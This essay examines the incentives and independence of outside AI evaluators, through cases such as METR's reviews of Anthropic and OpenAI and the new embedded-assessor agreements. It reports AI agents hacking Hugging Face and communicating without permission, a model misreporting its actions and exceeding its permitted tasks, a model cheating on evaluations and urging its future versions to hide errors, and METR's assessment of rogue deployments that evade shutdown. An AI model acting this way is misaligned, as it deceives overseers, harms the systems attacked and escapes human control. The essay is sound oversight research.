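Some of the relevant events happened long before the July grade. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for the first disclosure but missed some, and found a fourth incident only in August, while gathering records for METR. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low in February, the early version had already broken into an outside system, apparently without the company noticing. This suggests that Anthropic knew less about its models' behaviour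 than a reader would have assumed. It doesn't prove that the February grade was wrong, because a break-in during a test is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Neither grade comes with a probability, so it is difficult to say what would prove either one wrong. Even if "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over the next year and "low" meant 1 in 100, a year without a catastrophe would hardly help to show which was right. The two terms are close enough that the company has mixed them up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

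In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In September it designated the model Critical.

| Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July: the risk is very low | A catastrophe, or a series of serious near misses |
| Anthropic, September: the risk is low | A catastrophe would suggest it was too low, but hardly anything would show it was too high |
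| OpenAI, August: Critical ability cannot be ruled out | Only strong evidence that Astra falls short of the threshold |
| OpenAI, September: Astra is Critical | Repeated failure by skilled teams to get Astra to do what the threshold requires |

Someone who thought there was a 2% chance that Astra was Critical could say they couldn't rule it out, and so could someone who thought there was a 90% chance. The phrase protects its author whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. It may still be sensible to say during testing, provided the company takes precautions as though the model were Critical. The September designation is more informative because it is a claim about what the model can do, which others could test with access.

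The people behind these statements face no obvious penalty if they are wrong. Anthropic did revise its own grade in public, exposing itself to criticism it could have avoided by saying less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

### METR's check on Anthropic's judgement

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examines Bowman and colleagues' assessment, is the best-documented case of outsiders checking an internal risk judgement. METR spent about two months on the review. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the assessment, answered its questions in writing and in calls, and showed it a draft of the internal review.

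METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It also agreed with Anthropic about each of the nine ways in which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe. The assessment relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at long, complicated tasks. METR agreed.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complicated tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered.
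- It was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR mostly agreed, but thought Anthropic had overstated some of the evidence.

METR said that some of Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4's tendencies, and about how well the company could monitor the model, might be overconfident. It thought Anthropic's behavioural tests could have missed some kinds of bad intention. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but not enough to change that conclusion. METR was reassured by experience with earlier models and by Opus 4's limited capabilities. Limited capability was a good reason for reassurance in 2025, but it becomes a weaker one as models become more capable.

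The review also changed Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the final one listed 9 and 3, including some new ones. The most useful correction was to a factual claim Anthropic had made to METR, that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic could have made this claim honestly, but when METR asked for details, it investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

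METR still depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. It wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes. Unlike the checkers in the Gujarat experiment, who measured the factories' pollution again, METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's reasoning and did not repeat the underlying measurements.

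METR wasn't entirely consistent about the grade either, describing the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text. Two of its recommendations would help with this. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently, and to make more predictions about its models in advance. For example, Anthropic could state the probability that a search of old test records will uncover a break-in. If it had said 5% before its July search, everyone could have seen that the result counted against its judgement.

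METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports, and the company has again revised them in response. In March 2026 METR published a review of the February report on Opus 4.6 and a second review of a revised version. But the public version of the report did not yet include the revisions, and the same thing happened with a review METR published in May.

### A cancelled release and three dismissals

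Even an honest judgement is of little use if the company ignores it. OpenAI acted on its internal tests in late September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

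OpenAI had good reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched a new model the day the news broke. So internal evaluators can evidently stop a major product even at a bad time for the company.

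OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about how it would treat a warning of a rare catastrophe. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve the model. It was also under unusual pressure after its agents had broken into outside systems, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Its loss is limited, because it will keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Outsiders are also much more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a warning that managers overruled.

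In late May 2026, an internal OpenAI team noticed that AI agents were communicating without permission, but nobody escalated the significance of this, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office that cites OpenAI's report. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. The letter doesn't explain why the team's finding went no further. It may have been an honest failure to see the finding's importance, in which case better incentives for the evaluators would not have helped much.

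Within days of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which was examining the attack from outside. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that, by Korbak's written account, OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any confidential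 material.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with their request to preserve the ability to monitor models and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

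The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, so its account is hard to test, though employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. In its favour, the researchers had been openly critical before, and the company could have acted sooner if it had simply wanted to silence critics. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Against it, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the alleged leak was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board.

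The incentives of the evaluators who remain depend on what they think might happen to them. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in unvested shares if OpenAI fired them, and believes there is a 5% chance of being fired for speaking frankly with an outside evaluator. The expected loss from that conversation is $100,000, the same amount the evaluator in the earlier example would lose from a cancelled release.

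Clearer rules would help regardless of which side is right about the dismissals. The three researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. If OpenAI's account is true, it should lose little by publishing such rules, and honest employees would know they were safe. Without them, staff could reasonably conclude from the events of that week that they can safely report an unwelcome test result to their managers but not discuss it with an outside evaluator.

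## METR and other outside evaluators who take no fee

A developer has one fewer way to influence an outside evaluator who refuses payment. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment, accepts no compensation for assessing risk, so it can't lose a fee by reporting a danger. But it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, and they can refuse.

### METR's money

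METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but METR has clearly become much richer.

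METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In *FYI*, an earlier appeal for funds, METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The new rule seems a clear improvement, since many of these employees hold shares whose value could depend on what METR reports. But as worded, it covers only employees, so it might not exclude donations from an outside investor who owns part of a developer.

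METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its assessments of companies.

Developers still give METR free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In one investigation in July and August 2026, its team used about $400,000 of free tokens over six days. Brundage and colleagues estimated the price of a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so the tokens were worth about as much as a fee. They are a weaker inducement than cash, because METR can't pay salaries with them and used these for the investigation itself. Free access for METR's general research is more like income, since METR would otherwise have to buy it or do less research.

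With $71 million, METR could probably pay for much of its ordinary use of AI models, but it cannot use donations to buy access to a model that a developer has chosen to keep private.

### What a developer can still withhold

In the warning threshold, f is whatever an evaluator loses by giving any warning, not only fees. Suppose an evaluator values future access at 20, on a scale where a false alarm is a loss of 1 and a missed danger is a loss of 9. If a warning makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw access, f is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The evaluator then warns only if they think the probability of danger is above 50%, just like an evaluator who would lose 4 in fees.

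Even an evaluator who cares only about public safety can have a reason to keep developers happy. If publishing a minor criticism today might lose them the access they need to discover a much worse danger next year, leaving it out can look like the responsible choice. Dependence on access is therefore harder to remove than dependence on fees.

Confidentiality terms limit what evaluators can tell the public. METR said people should not regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Its terms have since improved, but its staff still work under tight restrictions. METR tells them not to base comments about developers on private information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between developers except in official communications. It also warns them that they could leak secrets by forecasting on public prediction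 markets if they may have inside knowledge of the topic.

These rules are sensible for people who hold other companies' secrets, but they make it hard for the evaluators who know most about unreleased models to build a public record of scored forecasts. Such a record would be one of the better ways to test their judgement.

Staff can also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and METR says it has to compete for researchers with AI companies, whose pay is rising sharply. An evaluator's staff may hope for much better-paid jobs at a developer long before they have any offer to disclose. A waiting period before such moves would make them less tempting, but it would make METR less attractive to recruits who could join a developer immediately.

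### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes tasks of that length half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

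The result depends enormously on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate the model, and counting it as a success could overestimate it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

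METR said that none of the three figures from its main measurement was robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgements on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other tests.

METR was more certain in an earlier evaluation. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom under METR's usual method, and nearly 900 times if METR discards the cheating attempts.

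METR's estimated range of 5 to 11,400 hours was so wide that almost any later finding would fit within it, which protected METR from a charge of error. But admitting so much doubt also hurt METR's standing with donors and forecasters, who value it largely for its time horizons. Transformer reported the failed measurement under the headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

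A proper scoring rule can quantify the penalty for false precision. For a 95% interval, a standard rule adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Measured in doublings, the interval from 5 to 40 hours has a width of 3. An evaluator who wanted to look more precise could report 10 to 20 hours, with a width of 1. But if the truth was 40 hours, one doubling outside that range, they would score 1 + 40 = 41, while an evaluator who honestly reported 5 to 40 hours would score 3. The narrow interval gives a better expected score only if the chance of such a miss is below 5%.

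Nobody can apply this rule to METR's estimate, because no later event will reveal the model's true time horizon. Only critics who noticed false precision could penalize METR for it. OpenAI could have checked METR's treatment of cheating, but it is not obvious which figure OpenAI would have preferred, because a low time horizon makes a model look safer and a high one makes it look more useful to customers.

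OpenAI had some control over what METR published. Its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account, and it could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This warning is fair, because readers can't know whether OpenAI would have treated an alarming conclusion the same way.

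METR took some reassurance from the model's misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught incidents through its own monitoring and reported them, which suggested that it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is consistent, but it means that a clean test record could come from either a safe model or a very dangerous one. METR thinks that telling the two apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

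### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents had behaved in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August and took no payment apart from free credits.

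OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the company had investigated the incident well.

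On 28 July, the day before it reached this agreement, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run all the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. The agreed questions also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

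OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit for the investigators and at first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and eventually shared 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. An evaluator who admits doubt may therefore get better access, at least when the developer wants the final report to be credible.

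The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed agents of their own and produced well over a thousand pages.

Wijk and colleagues describe serious problems with this work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to follow, so they had to rely substantially on the agents. The investigators expect that some errors remain, and they think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes and written better-calibrated accounts.

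Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts created a further problem, because instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the first one's work, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

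It is hard to say who would answer for a mistaken finding. An AI agent has no money or reputation to lose. OpenAI supplied the model and data and set the dates, but it did not write the findings. The three investigators put their names to the report, so a bad mistake would embarrass them and METR, though less so because they had warned readers to expect mistakes. The investigators have no fee to return or licence to lose. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on their work, so the same error could appear in both reports and look like independent confirmation.

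The most workable rule is probably that people who sign a report answer for all of it, as a senior accountant answers for a junior's errors. Readers would then need to know how well the signatories had checked the AI agents' work. If they compared 50 of the agents' claims, picked at random, with the transcripts and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. But this result would give critics a definite claim to test, unlike a general warning about errors.

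Wijk and colleagues were also unusually frank about their incentives. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions, and they stand by those conclusions.

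A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for such restrictive terms. The reader thought the law should force companies to accept outside investigators after sufficiently severe incidents. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure the investigators described, since a developer could not respond to a harsh report by denying them access next time.

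### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has more freedom when it writes about several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

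METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and shut it down. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

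This was an unwelcome conclusion for the companies, and none of them had a right to approve the report. They could still influence it in several ways:

- A company could leave the project without any public announcement, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information.
- It could remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR told readers about this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
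- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

If every company with alarming results used its right to withdraw quietly, the published report would look reassuring however dangerous the industry was. METR doesn't say that any company withdrew, and its published conclusion was not very reassuring. But readers of a more reassuring report written on the same terms would have good reason to wonder whether any companies had withdrawn.

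Avoiding comparisons between companies makes them easier to recruit, but it also weakens their incentive to improve. When four companies share one conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether all four had similar weaknesses or one was much worse, so they can't blame the most careless company or credit the most careful.

METR's summary gave no probability for "plausibly", and Anthropic gave none for "very low". Four months after the assessment period, OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack that nobody had authorised, which makes METR's concern look reasonable. The attack was an imperfect test of the conclusion, because OpenAI itself had launched the agents for an evaluation.

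METR described the project differently to the public and to its supporters. Its public summary said that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, called the same work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date, and said that METR could now state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Both descriptions could be true, since earlier assessments were not very rigorous and the terms had improved. Still, an evaluator that depends on donors has a reason to tell them that its work succeeded, just as a commercial auditor has a reason to reassure a client.

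### Epoch AI and the hidden sponsor of FrontierMath

METR has been open about its terms, but in an earlier case Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, was slow to disclose its funding. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

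OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about the partnership. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six of these mathematicians had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known.

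The secrecy made an impressive result harder to believe. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems. But people who already felt misled had less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

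Epoch responded by publishing who owned the problems and who could see the answers. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI, so that others could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the rest. This was probably the most useful change because, unlike an apology or fuller disclosure, it gave outsiders some evidence about whether access to the solutions had inflated a score.

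The financial cost to Epoch seems to have been small. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $8.5 million in general support from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025, four months after the disclosure, and $22.7 million more in October 2026. Perhaps donors thought Epoch had learned from the mistake, or valued its other work enough to overlook it. Either way, a non-profit evaluator can evidently hide an important conflict of interest and continue to grow.

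Epoch's page names everyone who has donated $70,000 or more. That is good practice, but a list of donations may not reveal every conflict, since a developer can pay for a particular piece of work instead of donating, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Readers need to see such payments disclosed alongside the test result.

### A standard form for access, funding and conflicts

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI evaluation come with a structured description of how evaluators did the work. Staufer and colleagues examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. Their proposed card has six headings. A card for the investigation at OpenAI might look like this:

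| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Two METR employees and one from Redwood; no fee, but free credits and a need for good relations with developers |
| Evaluation scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour; safeguards excluded |
| Methodology | AI agents did much of the analysis, with partial checks by people |
| Resource access | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers; no use of the main model |
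| Process integrity | OpenAI set the dates, could redact private information and commented on drafts |
| Review mechanisms | An outsider would need the private transcripts to repeat the analysis |

Wijk and colleagues published all of this, but it is spread across the text and footnotes of a long report. A standard card would make the information easier to find and compare with other evaluations, and would make omissions obvious. If FrontierMath had come with a card in November 2024, Epoch would have had to name OpenAI, leave the funding entry blank or lie. A standard card could also help evaluators negotiate with developers, because they could say that they publish the same details about everyone.

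Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may well be smaller for AI evaluators, who have reputations to protect and more expert readers, but disclosing a conflict in a card still does not make the card's judgement more accurate.

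A card also describes only published evaluations. If a developer withdraws halfway through an assessment, there may be no report to attach a card to. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with unfavourable drug trials that went unpublished, and many journals now refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. AI evaluators could announce each assessment when it starts and name the developer. Some developers would probably refuse these terms, but readers could see which assessments had begun and never produced a result.

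## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, working from transcripts that OpenAI had selected. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders far better access. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a developer and have access to some of its internal systems. Anthropic said the assessors' access would be "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. They would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry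 it won't be enough* (2026).

A developer could remove much of an evaluator's fear of losing access by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and giving up any right to block the report. How much these promises change evaluators' incentives therefore depends on the contract terms, which varied widely.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

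Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail, and Apollo has described many of the terms of its own arrangement. The terms for METR and Goodfire are much less clear.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not reported | Not reported |
| Question | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest training run of one kind? | What do a model's inner workings show during training? |
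| Pay | Not reported | None, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks | Not reported, but METR's policy is to take none for assessing risk | Not reported |
| Who approves staff | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access to employees | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not reported | Not reported |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not reported | Not reported |
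| What the assessor may publish | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | A report on released models only | Not reported | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's six researchers will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has already seen related behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

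METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which matters because an assessor who only checks the developer's list of concerns is unlikely to find a problem the developer overlooked. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. METR has had some success with narrow work of this kind. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

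An assessment's narrow scope limits what readers can conclude when it finds no problems. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, so its reports may reveal nothing about a different model or an earlier month. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

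### Pay, staff and future work

Transluce takes no fee, but it could still lose future work with OpenAI. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason not to upset OpenAI during the first six weeks. It would be freer to criticise if OpenAI had committed to the second assessment before seeing the results of the first.

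OpenAI must also approve every member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security and confidentiality risks and for conflicts of interest. Any developer would check outsiders before giving them access to its unreleased models. But staff who hope to return in 2027 know that OpenAI will probably decide whether they can, and OpenAI could use the checks to keep out its harsher critics. OpenAI is also an odd choice to screen for conflicts of interest, because the conflicts that should worry the public most are ties to OpenAI.

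Goodfire seems to have the weakest claim to independence. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

If an embarrassing publication made another $5 billion offer one percentage point less likely, the expected cost to Goodfire's owners could be as much as $50 million, around a hundred times the price of a limited audit. The true figure is probably much lower, because their refusal of the earlier offer suggests they think Goodfire is worth at least as much on its own. But a possible takeover is a larger conflict of interest than most job offers, and readers of Goodfire's findings should know about it.

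A cooling-off period before assessors could join the developer would reduce the personal side of this problem. Neither Transluce's announcement nor accounts of the other three agreements mention one, although the announcement refers readers to a separate independence policy. They also don't say whether assessors must disclose talks about jobs, the same gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist. Apollo's team will work beside OpenAI's researchers for four months, so job talks would not be surprising. Even without such talks, the team may come to see those researchers as friends, as Chiodo warned.

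### What employees may tell Apollo

NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

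There are good reasons for such a rule, since an employee may be wrong or repeating a rumour, and OpenAI would find it hard to disown a claim it had formally confirmed. But a refusal could mean that the claim is false, true but commercially sensitive, or true and embarrassing. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The summary doesn't say that this also applies to attestations.

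OpenAI's lawyers might advise it not to confirm even an accurate claim. California sued the company that same week, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A formal attestation could become evidence in such a case.

Attestation may also make employees less willing to talk. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, OpenAI learns what an employee has said, and if it has approved only a few people to speak, it may be able to guess who said it. The dismissals in the autumn already gave OpenAI's staff reason to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness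 about redactions. Private interviews would protect employees better, provided that a later request for attestation did not identify them.

### When a report finds nothing

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If its report mentions no serious problem, readers won't know whether Transluce found none or found one in an internal model and couldn't disclose it, even if everything in the report is true.

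Suppose that 200 of 1,000 assessments involve a serious problem, and that the assessors find it in 160 of them. If they can publish everything, 840 reports will mention no problem, including 40 where the assessors missed one. If the terms instead prevent them from publishing half of the problems they find, 920 reports will mention no problem, including 120 where there is one.

Assessors can help readers by saying when important evidence is missing. But developers also remove harmless secrets, so suppose that 30% of reports with no hidden problem contain such a notice.

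| Reports that mention no problem | Number | Share where a serious problem exists |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors can publish everything | 840 | 4.8% |
| Assessors can't publish half of the problems they find, and give no notice | 920 | 13% |
| Same limits, and the report contains a notice | 332 | 28% |
| Same limits, and the report contains no notice | 588 | 4.8% |

A reader who sees no notice can be as confident as if the assessors could publish everything, but only if the assessors always give a notice when they have to leave out a problem. A notice becomes less informative as more harmless reports contain one. If every report has the same notice, the figure returns to 13%.

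The ban on results about internal-only models could have this effect. It applies whatever Transluce finds, so readers can't infer anything about the findings from knowing that the ban exists. Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it is less clear whether it could say the same about what it found in an internal model.

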